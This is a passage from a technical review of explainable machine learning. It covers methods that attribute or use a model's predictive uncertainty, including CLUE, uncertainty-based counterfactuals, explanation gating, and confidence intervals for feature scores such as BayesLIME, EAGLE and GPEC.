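| Covariance of LRP scores, with interactions | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

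The dropout ensemble is ten copies of one network, each with different neurons switched off at random. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are reliable only near the original input, and removing features moves the input away from it. The diagonal outperforms direct LRP by a small margin for both kinds of ensemble.

They also trained five image networks to classify faces as male or female, using only pictures of people without glasses. For faces with glasses, the glasses accounted for much of the uncertainty. Further training on the omitted pictures of people with glasses reduced that uncertainty and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. The test used the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, so it shows that the method can identify a known gap in the data, but not how often it would find an unknown one.

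The interactions can themselves be informative. For German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, R linked the uncertainty to high renewable output combined with low demand around midnight. This suggested that the difference between demand and renewable output was the important quantity, and over the whole month uncertainty did tend to be higher when that difference was low.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) note that the covariance method is valid only if the attribution method is linear and its scores add up to the prediction. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP don't qualify, because their random variation adds to the covariance.

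### The smallest change that removes the doubt

Instead of dividing uncertainty among the features, one can look for a similar input about which the network is confident. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, do this with a generative model, a second network that turns a short code z into a realistic input g(z). Starting from the code of the original input x, their method, CLUE, adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

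uncertainty at g(z) + distance between g(z) and x.

The explanation is the difference between the final input and the original. The generative model keeps the search realistic. Without it, changing pixels along the gradient of the uncertainty produced an image that looked like noise, but the network classified it confidently.

In a user study, graduate students in machine learning saw one case about which a network was uncertain and a similar one about which it was confident. They then had to predict whether the network would be confident about a third case. Ten people answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the confident example:

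| Source of the confident example | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| Gradient of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

This is more direct evidence of usefulness than most attribution methods have, because the task was to predict the network's behaviour. But the groups were small, and the questions covered only two datasets with few features.

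CLUE's explanations depend on the quality of the generative model. Antorán and colleagues found that if this model is too simple, just encoding and decoding an image reduces the network's uncertainty. CLUE then highlights details that the generative model can't reproduce, whether or not they made the network uncertain. An input may also have several good explanations. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to find a varied set of them and to summarise groups of uncertain inputs.

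CLUE did poorly in the tests by Iversen and colleagues partly because it is designed to find ways to reduce uncertainty, and there is little to reduce when the network is already confident. Averaged over the 200 most uncertain cases, its scores identified 85% of the noise features, compared with 5% for random cases.

### Predictions with several connected parts

Many models predict a whole sequence, such as the temperature for each hour of tomorrow. The sequence's uncertainty depends on both the uncertainty of each part and how closely the parts are linked. If two normally distributed outputs go from uncorrelated to a correlation of 0.92 without changing their variances, their joint entropy falls by 1.35 bits. A method that explains each output separately would give no score to a feature that caused this drop.

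Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, therefore define three games for outputs Y₁ to Y_T:

- **Marginal:** the entropy of each output on its own.
- **Sequential:** the entropy of each output once the earlier ones are known.
- **Joint:** the entropy of all the outputs together.

Because joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies, a feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores. The sum of its marginal scores minus its joint score measures how much the feature strengthens or weakens the dependence between outputs.

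In an artificial example with four inputs and four outputs, the input x4 affects only the correlations between outputs. Its marginal scores are all zero, but it has the largest negative sequential scores. In a model of bicycle rentals over eight periods of the day, the temperature at 6 a.m. on one weekend day reduced the joint uncertainty while making rentals in the different periods more dependent on each other.

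Koenen and colleagues also compared two models that forecast electricity use about equally well. Dependence between time steps accounted for much more of the attribution in Chronos, a large pretrained model, than in DeepAR, an earlier neural forecaster. Two ways of estimating the entropies agreed for DeepAR but differed substantially for Chronos, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All three games use averaged entropy, so a feature that affects only the mean of a normally distributed output still gets zero attribution in each.

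### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

An attribution can be exact and still mislead if the network's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose a network gives its answers a probability of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. The entropy of its output is 0.08 bits, while a calibrated probability of 0.8 would give 0.72 bits. Scores based on the smaller number correctly describe the network's output confidence but are a poor guide to its risk of error. Ensembles can fail in the same way when their members make the same mistake.

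For a single network with two classes, entropy depends only on the predicted probability. Explaining the entropy can still be useful, but it adds no information about how reliable that probability is.

The choice of uncertainty estimate matters in practice. Wang and colleagues measured how well several estimates correlated with prediction loss on medical data. For lung cancer, the average correlation was 0.68 for the entropy of the prediction, 0.30 for random dropout and 0.18 for an ensemble. For colorectal cancer, the ensemble's correlation was −0.26, although its results varied widely between runs. A doctor who used attributions of that ensemble's uncertainty to choose the next test could look for the cause of uncertainty in the wrong patients.

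## The case for uncertainty as the foundation of explanation

The methods in the last section treat uncertainty as one more output to explain. Sokol and colleagues go further and argue that uncertainty should help define what a good explanation is. In their view, researchers have patched explanation methods with improvised rules because they ignored the information in a model's uncertainty. Their test case is the counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the input that would lead to a different decision. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their account had held $10,000 more.

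### What people want from a counterfactual

The original method looks for the nearest input that gets the desired decision and tries to change as few features as possible. The result is often unrealistic or meaningless, so researchers have added further requirements. Sokol and colleagues list ten requirements in all. Most have several competing formulas, usually based on some distance between inputs. A sensible distance is hard to define because nobody knows how many years of age equal $1,000 of income, and an ordinary distance can't reflect that people only get older.

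Sokol and colleagues replace six of the ten requirements with conditions on the model's probabilities and uncertainty:

| Requirement | Meaning | Condition on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | the model makes the desired decision | high probability of the desired class |
| Plausibility | the input could occur in real life | epistemic uncertainty near 0 |
| Connectedness | similar real cases surround it | average epistemic uncertainty near 0 in a small neighbourhood |
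| Discriminativeness | it clearly belongs to the new class | aleatoric uncertainty near 0 |
| Robustness | new data would not overturn the decision | average total uncertainty near 0 in a small neighbourhood |
| Feasibility | a series of realistic steps leads to it | average epistemic uncertainty near 0 around every step |

Plausibility can be expressed in terms of epistemic uncertainty, which tends to be high where there is little training data, and unrealistic inputs lie in those regions. The other four requirements are harder to express this way. Similarity and sparsity (changing few features) still need a distance measure. Actionability, which rules out advice such as becoming younger, needs someone to specify which features can change. Sokol and colleagues expect the robustness condition to promote stability, which means that similar people get similar advice.

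The probability alone can't separate these requirements. An ensemble can give the same average probability of "approve" whether its members agree or disagree, as in the earlier "bird" example. If they agree on 0.7, the new input lies where approved and refused applicants overlap. If they disagree widely, it probably lies where the bank has few records.

### The search

The search for a counterfactual starts at the original input x. At each step it samples points from a small ball B around the current candidate x′ and adds up their uncertainties to get EU_B (epistemic) and AU_B (aleatoric). It then moves x′ in the direction that increases

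log p − λ₁ exp(EU_B) while p < 0.5,

log p − λ₁ exp(EU_B) − λ₂ exp(AU_B) once p ≥ 0.5,

where p is the probability of the desired class, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. It stops when p reaches a chosen target or the steps run out. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually high near the boundary between classes, so penalising it from the start could prevent the search from crossing.

There are two versions. The uncertainty-only version adds λ₂ exp(AU_max), where AU_max is the highest aleatoric uncertainty in the ball. This term favours candidates close to the boundary, so it substitutes for measuring distance. The distance version omits that term and, once p reaches 0.5, subtracts λ₂(‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂), where the first norm is the sum of the absolute changes and the second is the straight-line distance.

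### Results on tabular data

Sokol and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets, keeping only the numerical features, with ensembles of 20 small neural networks. They compared them with four existing methods. These are the results for three of those methods on FICO, a dataset about credit:

| Method | 1 − p | Distance from the original | Distance from the nearest real case | Features changed |
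|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 0.021 | 5.38 | 3.50 | 99.8% |
| Uncertainty and distance | 0.342 | 2.59 | 0.50 | 100% |
| DICE | 0.250 | 3.67 | 0.94 | 86.3% |
| FACE | 0.396 | 2.27 | 0 | 82.7% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.487 | 3.35 | 0.77 | 99.9% |

FACE scores a perfect 0 for distance from the nearest real case because it picks its counterfactuals from the training data. The fourth method, CLUE, found no counterfactual on eight of the nine datasets, but it was designed to reduce uncertainty rather than to change decisions.

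The uncertainty-only version reached an average probability of at least 0.95 for the desired class on every dataset, but its counterfactuals were often far from the original input. The distance version's counterfactuals were closer on all nine datasets, but its decisions were less certain, with an average probability of only 0.51 on the Titanic passenger data. Both versions failed badly on the breast cancer data, where the distance version's counterfactuals were on average 755 units from the original, compared with 2.4 for DICE. A counterfactual that requires an applicant to change every feature is also not very useful as advice.

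Sokol and colleagues conclude that the distance version is "highly competitive", which is fair for most of the datasets. The evidence that low epistemic uncertainty makes a counterfactual realistic is weaker. They report that the conditions based on low uncertainty did best on plausibility when they combined the datasets. But when the nine datasets are taken individually, adding the plausibility condition to a search for high probability brought the counterfactuals closer to real cases on only three and moved them further away on the other six. The connectedness condition, which averages over a neighbourhood, brought them closer on six. The test uses the kind of distance that they criticise, so it can't settle the question.

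### How much depends on the uncertainty estimate

Uncertainty depends on which types of model one considers. Sokol and colleagues illustrate this with a point far from any training data. If only straight boundaries between the classes are allowed, all the boundaries that fit the data may put the point in the same class, and the epistemic uncertainty is low. If curved boundaries are allowed too, some put the point in a different class, and the uncertainty is high. The same counterfactual can therefore be plausible under one assumption and implausible under the other.

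How the ensemble is trained also matters. The main experiments used DARE, a technique that regularises the networks' weights to get better uncertainty estimates. When Sokol and colleagues used a standard ensemble, its members agreed so closely that epistemic uncertainty was mostly near zero and penalising it had almost no effect. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the searches for plausibility, connectedness and feasibility all ended at the same average distance from the original as the search for validity alone. Sokol and colleagues accept that their approach needs reliable uncertainty estimates, and that these are sometimes impossible to get.

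The proof by Günther and colleagues that counterfactuals are uninformative about unrestricted functions also still applies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 32-year-old applicant whom a bank advises to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies. She assumes that the advice will still hold at that age and that a balance above $14,000 would do no harm, but a complex network could violate both assumptions. The paper proposes that the bank also state a region in which the advice is guaranteed to work. In its example from German credit data, savings of 100 marks or more are enough, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

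Sokol and colleagues take a step in this direction by averaging uncertainty over a neighbourhood. But an average over sampled points guarantees nothing about the points in between unless there is a limit on how quickly the network's output can change.

### When to withhold an explanation

Sokol and colleagues suggest that uncertainty could also be a basis for feature scores, but they tested only counterfactuals. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, leave the scores as they are and use uncertainty to decide whether to show them:

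- If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training for this case.
- If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual, because the other class is probably close by.
- If both are low, give feature scores, because they should be stable.

They checked the last rule on ten tabular datasets. For each case, they slightly altered the input 30 times and recorded the largest change in the SHAP scores relative to the change in the input. If the rule is right, this instability should rise with aleatoric uncertainty. When they estimated uncertainty from the labels of nearby training examples, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.31 on the wine dataset to 0.68 on the iris dataset. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised the wine correlation to 0.52 and didn't lower the correlation on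 any dataset. When they used an ensemble's entropy as the estimate, the same step lowered the correlation on five of the ten datasets, so the benefit of leaving out these cases depends on how uncertainty is measured.

Higher aleatoric uncertainty should mean a shorter distance to the counterfactual. The correlation between the two was between −0.45 and −0.89 when uncertainty was estimated from nearby examples, but between −0.69 and 0.30 when it was estimated with the ensemble. The stronger correlation follows partly from the definitions, because Zhu and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest training example with a different label, and their estimate from nearby examples is high when those examples have different labels.

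The argument for withholding explanations of uncertain predictions rests mainly on two illustrations, a sample of glass and an image of a digit, each the most epistemically uncertain case in its dataset. SHAP attributed the glass's classification mainly to its barium content and refractive index, and a plot of these two features showed that the sample was unlike the training data, which is a good reason to distrust the prediction. But the SHAP scores may still correctly describe how the model made the prediction, and a developer looking for the cause of an error would want them. Lenders following this rule would refuse explanations to applicants with unusual circumstances, who may need them most.

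*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) estimates the quality of explanations directly instead of using uncertainty as a stand-in for it. It trains a separate model on explanations whose quality is already known, and withholds both the prediction and the explanation when the estimated quality is too low. However, someone has to supply the quality ratings for training.

### When an explanation is worth computing

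Uncertainty is often much cheaper to compute than an explanation. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty first and skip the explanation if it is too high. If the uncertainty estimate takes m runs of the model, the explanation takes d runs and the user skips a share ν of the cases, the cost relative to explaining everything is

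q = m/d + (1 − ν).

With 50 runs for the uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and half of the cases skipped, q is 0.51.

The saving is worthwhile only if the skipped explanations would have been poor. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the inputs and measured how stable the ranking of the features was, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They found strong negative correlations between uncertainty and stability in nearly all settings. For pictures of tomato leaves the correlation was −1.0, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares averages over 100 images at seven noise levels. Any two quantities would give the same result if one rose steadily with noise and the other fell steadily.

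A better test compares individual cases under the same noise. On three tabular datasets, SHAP rankings were most stable for the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and much less stable for the third with the highest. Mikriukov and colleagues also measured average stability before and after skipping the more uncertain half of a mixed set of noisy inputs:

| Dataset | Random forest with SHAP | Neural network with LIME |
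|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 → 0.777 | 0.747 → 0.725 |
| Beans | 0.821 → 0.937 | 0.635 → 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 → 0.965 | 0.751 → 0.811 |

Stability fell slightly for the neural network on the wine data, where uncertainty varies less from case to case and so is a poorer guide. For SHAP on the bean data, 99.6% of the explanations left after filtering had a τ of at least 0.7. The reported figures imply that about 81% met this standard before filtering, and that the filter discarded 39% of the explanations that met it. Some of the filter's success may come from detecting the noisiest inputs.

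The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the features that SHAP scored highest with typical values and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds. The change was larger for cases with low uncertainty, so they concluded that the scores for these cases were more faithful. But the log-odds of confident predictions start further from zero, so replacing features can reduce them more, whatever the quality of the scores. Moving a prediction from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the log-odds by 4.6, while moving one from 0.6 to 0.5 changes them by only 0.4, and squaring makes the first change about 130 times as large as the second. A comparison with randomly chosen features would help to show whether the larger changes come from more faithful scores or just from more confident predictions.

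They also propose using the same signal in the opposite way, by explaining every case but using more computation on the uncertain ones. Their experiments don't test this. Explanations that use little computation may be unstable in uncertain cases because the model's output itself changes rapidly there, and a method that uses more computation would not fix that.

### Reducing the user's uncertainty

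So far the uncertainty has been the model's. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, start instead from the uncertainty of the person who receives the explanation. Let ŷ be the prediction, e the explanation and u a summary of what the user already understands about the case. They measure the value of an explanation by the conditional mutual information

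I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e),

the average number of bits by which e reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction. The best explanation is the one with the highest value in some permitted set, such as all explanations that reveal at most three features.

Suppose two users both know the rule in the three-input example. The first can't see any of the inputs, while the second sees all three and can already predict the output.

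| Explanation | Value to the first user (bits) | Value to the second user (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.549 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.049 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.704 | 0 |
| the output itself | 0.954 | 0 |

Nothing is worth explaining to the second user. The values also change as the first user learns. Once they know x1, revealing x2 is worth 0.156 bits, about three times as much as before. On this definition, no feature has a single correct score, because its value depends on what the user already knows.

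For linear models with normally distributed inputs, Jung and Nardelli show that the best features to reveal are the ones that, together with the user's summary u, predict the output with the smallest squared error. Suppose ŷ = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3, where the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1. The best feature to reveal to someone who knows nothing is x1, which cuts the variance of ŷ from 14 to 5. If the user already judges cases by x1, the best feature is x2, which cuts the variance from 5 to 1. To apply this, the system needs to collect the user's summaries for a sample of cases. In the paper's demonstration, which predicts the brightness of pixels in aerial photographs of Helsinki, a simple average of nearby pixels stands in for the user's summary.

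The table also shows a serious problem. The output itself has the highest value to the first user, so an explanation could score perfectly by repeating the prediction, unless the choice of permitted explanations rules this out. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan already knows that it did, and if u includes the prediction, every explanation is worth 0 bits. The second user's zero is questionable for a similar reason, since a loan officer may have learned from experience which applications the network refuses and still not know why. The measure suits people who want to anticipate a model's decisions better than people who want to understand a decision already made. Like all mutual information, it is also an average over inputs.

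*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) builds the user's uncertainty into training. The method minimises the prediction error plus λH(ŷ | u), where H(ŷ | u) is the entropy of the prediction ŷ given the user's information u. This pushes the model towards predictions that the user can anticipate. In one application, detecting hate speech, u records whether a message contains certain keywords. A large λ makes the model easier to anticipate but can make it less accurate. A model that always made the same prediction would have zero entropy and count as perfectly explainable.

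Estimating such quantities is difficult when the explanation is text. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, leave out the user and estimate the mutual information between an explanation and the label, after converting each text into a list of at least 1,024 numbers. Their estimate depends on how well a second model can predict the label from this list, and can be higher or lower than the true value. They told ChatGPT the label and had it write explanations, so an explanation could score well just by revealing the label.

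## How certain a feature score can be

A more modest use of uncertainty is to treat each score as an estimate that needs an error bar, without settling what makes an explanation good. If a lender's software gives income a score of 0.30, the applicant has reason to ask whether a second run would give 0.28 or −0.10.

A feature's score can vary for three reasons. The explainer runs the network on a limited number of altered inputs, so the score depends partly on which ones it drew. Several networks may fit the training data equally well and still give different scores. The applicant may also be close to a winding decision boundary between approvals and refusals, where small differences between applicants change the scores a lot. An interval around the score usually accounts for only one of these sources of error.

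### Error from sampling

LIME fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs, and the fitted weights are the scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned this into a Bayesian regression called BayesLIME. It assumes that the output for a mask z is

f(z) = zᵀφ + ε,

where φ is the list of scores and ε is normal noise with variance σ²/π(z). The weight π(z) is larger for masks close to the original input, so these count as more precise. Before any runs, each score has a normal distribution around 0 with variance σ². Let Z be the table of masks, W the diagonal matrix of their weights and y the list of outputs. After the runs, the scores have

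mean φ̂ = VZᵀWy and covariance σ²V, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹.

The diagonal of σ²V gives the variance of each score. The method estimates σ² from how badly the linear model fits. BayesSHAP does the same with KernelSHAP's weights.

A user can calculate from this how many runs a given precision requires. If each mask has a 50% chance of keeping a feature, the variance of that feature's score after N masks is about 4σ²/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average weight. With σ = 0.2, an average weight of 0.5 and 100 masks, the 95% interval is ±0.11. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 490 masks. Slack and colleagues use a similar estimate to choose the number of runs. They also propose focused sampling, which prioritizes masks whose predicted output is most uncertain, and report an average gain in stability of 53%.

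To check the 95% intervals, the researchers refitted the same linear model on 10,000 masks and treated its weights as the true values. This tests whether the intervals contain the weights that more sampling would give, but it can't test whether a linear model describes the network.

In the three-input example at (1,1,0), with 0 for absent features and equal weights for all masks, LIME's scores for x1 and x2 each converge to 1/2. The fitted model is off by 0.25 on all four possible outputs, including the one for the unmasked input, where it predicts 0.75 instead of 1. After 10,000 masks, the interval around each score is only ±0.01, but the model is still off by 0.25. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, the interval shrinks to zero while the linear model's bias remains. The estimate of σ² reflects this bias, so a user who checks both the interval and the estimate gets some warning.

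The example has only four different masks, so running the network once on each gives all the information this explanation could use. The interval still shrinks with further runs because the formula counts each repeated mask as new evidence, although the network returns the same output for that mask every time.

### Choosing the next query

Random masks can be wasteful, since some teach the explainer much more than others. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, introduced EAGLE, which keeps BayesLIME's linear model but picks each query by its expected information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the scores. For this model the gain is

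½ log₂(1 + π(z) zᵀVz) bits,

so the best query is the one with the largest π(z) zᵀVz. The factor zᵀVz is large if the mask tests a combination of scores that is still uncertain, and π(z) keeps the search close to the input. Focused sampling in BayesLIME ignores the weight of the candidate mask.

In the earlier three-input example at (1,1,0), only x1 and x2 can be switched off. Here the full input has a weight of 1, and a mask with one feature missing has a weight of 1/2. V starts as the identity matrix, so π(z) zᵀVz is 2 for the full input and 1/2 for each mask with one feature missing. EAGLE therefore queries the full input first. The update adds π(z) zzᵀ to V⁻¹. The table also shows what a second query, with x2 switched off, would do. Variances and covariances are in units of σ².

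| Latest query | Scores of x1, x2 | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| both features on, output 1 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667, 0.667 | −0.333 |
| x2 off, output 0 | 0.25, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.625 | −0.25 |

After the first query the covariance is negative because the sum of the two scores is known more precisely than how it divides between them. Switching off x2 helps to separate the scores and is worth 0.208 bits. But EAGLE's rule ranks a repeat of the full input higher, at 0.368 bits, even though the network would return 1 again and the repeat would add no information. Exact repeats should be rare in the experiments by Chugh and colleagues, who draw 1,000 random candidates for each batch of ten queries and use up to 50 image regions. The rule still treats misfit as noise that a second run could average out.

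The network's outputs also don't affect the choice, because V depends only on the masks and their weights. EAGLE therefore can't concentrate its queries where the linear model fits badly.

Chugh and colleagues measured stability by explaining each input several times and comparing the top five features between runs. They used 50 inputs from each of six datasets, with 500 queries per explanation. Identical sets score 1, and two sets that share four of their five features score 0.67.

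| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| Gamma telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.648 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 0.920 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree, was more stable on COMPAS, and GLIME, which draws its samples from close to the input, was more stable on ImageNet. BayesLIME's stability scores were within 0.03 of LIME's on the four tabular datasets, which seems inconsistent with the 53% gain reported earlier, although the two papers measure stability differently. These scores don't measure accuracy, since a method that always named the same five features would score 1.

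EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty about the scores as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This comparison favours EAGLE because it measures the reduction with nearly the same quantity that EAGLE maximises. EAGLE also saves queries more than time. On COMPAS, 500 queries took EAGLE 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 and LIME 0.11. LIME could run roughly 40,000 queries in the time EAGLE took, so choosing queries carefully is worthwhile only when the network is slow or expensive to run.

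### Error from the choice of model

More masks make one network's scores more precise, but they can't remove the differences in scores between networks that fit the data equally well. A direct way to measure those differences is to explain several networks and calculate the spread of their scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) applies this approach to network variants produced by an ensemble, by random dropout of neurons (MC-Dropout) or weights (MC-DropConnect), and by Flipout, which draws the weights from a learned distribution. For each feature, it computes the mean score μ, the standard deviation s and the coefficient of variation s/μ.

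The squares of these standard deviations are the diagonal entries of the covariance table that Bley and colleagues use to explain an ensemble's uncertain predictions. Error bars based on these standard deviations can be wide even when the prediction is certain. In the earlier example, the two members with scores (3,1) and (1,3) make the same prediction, but each feature's score is 2 ± 1.

The coefficient of variation is less reliable because it becomes very large when the mean is near zero. A feature that scores 0.10 in one network and −0.08 in another has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so its coefficient is 9, although it hardly matters in either network. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found low variation for guided backpropagation on photographs, faces and house prices. Guided backpropagation is a form of the gradient that discards negative signals as it passes them back through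 the network. Low variation doesn't necessarily make a method better, since a method that ignored the network's weights would show none.

Refitted models can also share the same mistake. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, looked for intervals that contain the explanation of the best possible model, which nobody has. They generated data from linear rules with three features, of which the first two had a correlation of 0.99, and drew 100 examples for each of 100 rules. The explanation was each feature's average absolute Shapley value. They aimed for intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time:

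| Source of the interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 100 refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| All models with nearly the lowest training loss | 100% | 3.93 |
| Models drawn from the Bayesian posterior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal method | 96% | 1.05 |

The refitted models failed because ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the true weights of the two correlated features are 1 and 0, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 give almost the same predictions with half the penalty. The penalty pulls every refit towards equal weights, so the refitted models all have nearly the same wrong weights.

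The interval in the table's second row runs from the lowest to the highest score among all models whose training loss is within a proven margin of the minimum. It needs no assumption about which models are likely, but here it is about four times as wide as the Bayesian and conformal ones. The conformal method draws models at random from a prior distribution. Each model labels the real inputs, and a new model learns from those labels. Because the labelling model is known, Marx and colleagues can measure how far the new model's explanation is from the right one. They use roughly the 95th percentile of these errors as the margin around the explanation of the real data.

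Both methods depend on the prior. When the true weights were centred on 1 but the prior was centred on 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 75%, while conformal coverage rose to 99% with intervals slightly wider than necessary.

The prior is the weak point for neural networks. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the conformal intervals became negligibly wide once there were 10,000 training examples. But the guarantee is an average over networks drawn from the prior, which have random weights and don't recognise digits, so it is unclear how much the guarantee means for a trained network. Results on real tabular data varied. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight clearly mattered for cars' fuel economy, while the intervals for features of wine overlapped too much to rank them. Someone auditing a particular deployed network doesn't need these intervals, because that network is already known.

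### Error near a complicated boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who get the same diagnosis from a network. The decision boundary winds between and around them, so the gradient gives each patient a different top feature. A doctor who saw only one explanation might wrongly assume that it applied to similar patients.

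The simplest check is to make many copies of the input, add a little noise to each, and compute the feature's score on every copy. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, use the median of these scores because they can bound it without knowing the scores' distribution. Each score falls below the median with probability 1/2, so the number of scores below it follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With ten noisy copies, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the median with probability 97.9%. An interval for the mean would rely on a normal approximation that needs many copies, and one extreme score could shift the interval.

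Hill and colleagues instead predict where scores will be unreliable from the shape of the boundary. Their method, GPEC, uses a Gaussian process, a model that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar inputs. The uncertainty of a feature's score at x is

k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k,

where K holds the similarities among inputs that already have explanations, k their similarities to x, and Σ the sampling variance of their scores. Suppose there is one such input and every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. If its similarity to x is 0.9 and its score is exact, the uncertainty is 0.19. At a similarity of 0.3 it rises to 0.91. If the similarity is 0.9 but the sampling variance is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.46. The same formula thus combines boundary error with sampling error.

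The similarity between two boundary points is exp(−λd), where d is the length of the shortest path between them along the boundary. With λ = 1, two points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 if the boundary is straight, and 0.05 if it winds so much that the path is three units long. For other inputs, the method averages over boundary points and gives more weight to the nearest ones. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat section of the boundary lowers this similarity. Lower similarity alone doesn't guarantee more uncertainty, because bending can also lower k(x,x), the first term of the formula, unless the similarities are rescaled.

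They tested GPEC by training increasingly regularised models, which should have smoother boundaries. The table gives average uncertainty for the least and most regularised model of each kind.

| Dataset and model | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, boosted trees | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.085 → 0.045 |
| Census, boosted trees | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.037 → 0.037 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
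| MNIST, neural network | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.025 → 0.008 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.378 → 0.063 | 0.030 → 0.007 | 2.605 → 0.666 |

GPEC has a clear advantage for the tree models. For the neural networks, all three estimates fell by roughly similar proportions, so the sampling error alone reflected the smoother model. On CIFAR-10 photographs, GPEC's estimate barely fell, from 0.029 to 0.028. The test also assumes that a smoother boundary makes explanations more reliable, and it doesn't check the scores themselves.

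Boundary error may not be an error. If the network responds to different features in the two patients, both explanations are right. The uncertainty is then about whether a score applies to similar cases, which is more useful to a doctor looking for a general pattern than to a developer studying one decision.

In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) study a related kind of variation in explanations of image classifications. They ask why the network chose its class instead of each plausible alternative, and mark the pixels whose scores vary most between the resulting explanations. When the network was wrong, these uncertain pixels often overlapped with the pixels in the original explanation.

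### The explanation as a message

All these methods measure the error of a particular procedure. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how many queries any procedure would need. They treat the unknown explanation as a message sent over a noisy channel. Each mask is an input to the channel, the network's output is the received signal, and the explainer must decode the message.

Finding 2 relevant features among 12 means picking one of 66 pairs, which requires log₂ 66 = 6.04 bits. If the network is linear apart from normal noise with variance σ², one query provides

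½ log₂(1 + Var(zᵀφ)/σ²) bits,

where the variance is over the explanations considered possible in advance. Let C be the largest value that any mask can achieve. The number of queries T must then satisfy

- T > (k/C) log₂(d/k) to find k relevant features among d (sparse explanation)
- T > (d/C) log₂(B/δ) to find all d scores, in a range of ±B, to a precision of δ (dense explanation).

With 100 features and C = 1, finding five relevant ones takes at least 22 queries, while scoring all 100 to within a hundredth of B takes at least 664. This is one reason LIME, which can be limited to a few features, may need fewer queries than KernelSHAP.

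Karakaya and Ercetin simulated the case of 2 features among 12 with σ = 0.1. The optimal decoder fits a model to each of the 66 pairs and keeps the best. Its success rate rose sharply near the number of queries at which the estimated information reached 6.04 bits. Lasso, the sparse regression used in LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares on all 12 features needed the most. With more queries than the optimal decoder needs but fewer than Lasso needs, the outputs are enough to identify the right features, but Lasso often misses them. This gap is hard to close because trying every combination is impractical for large inputs.

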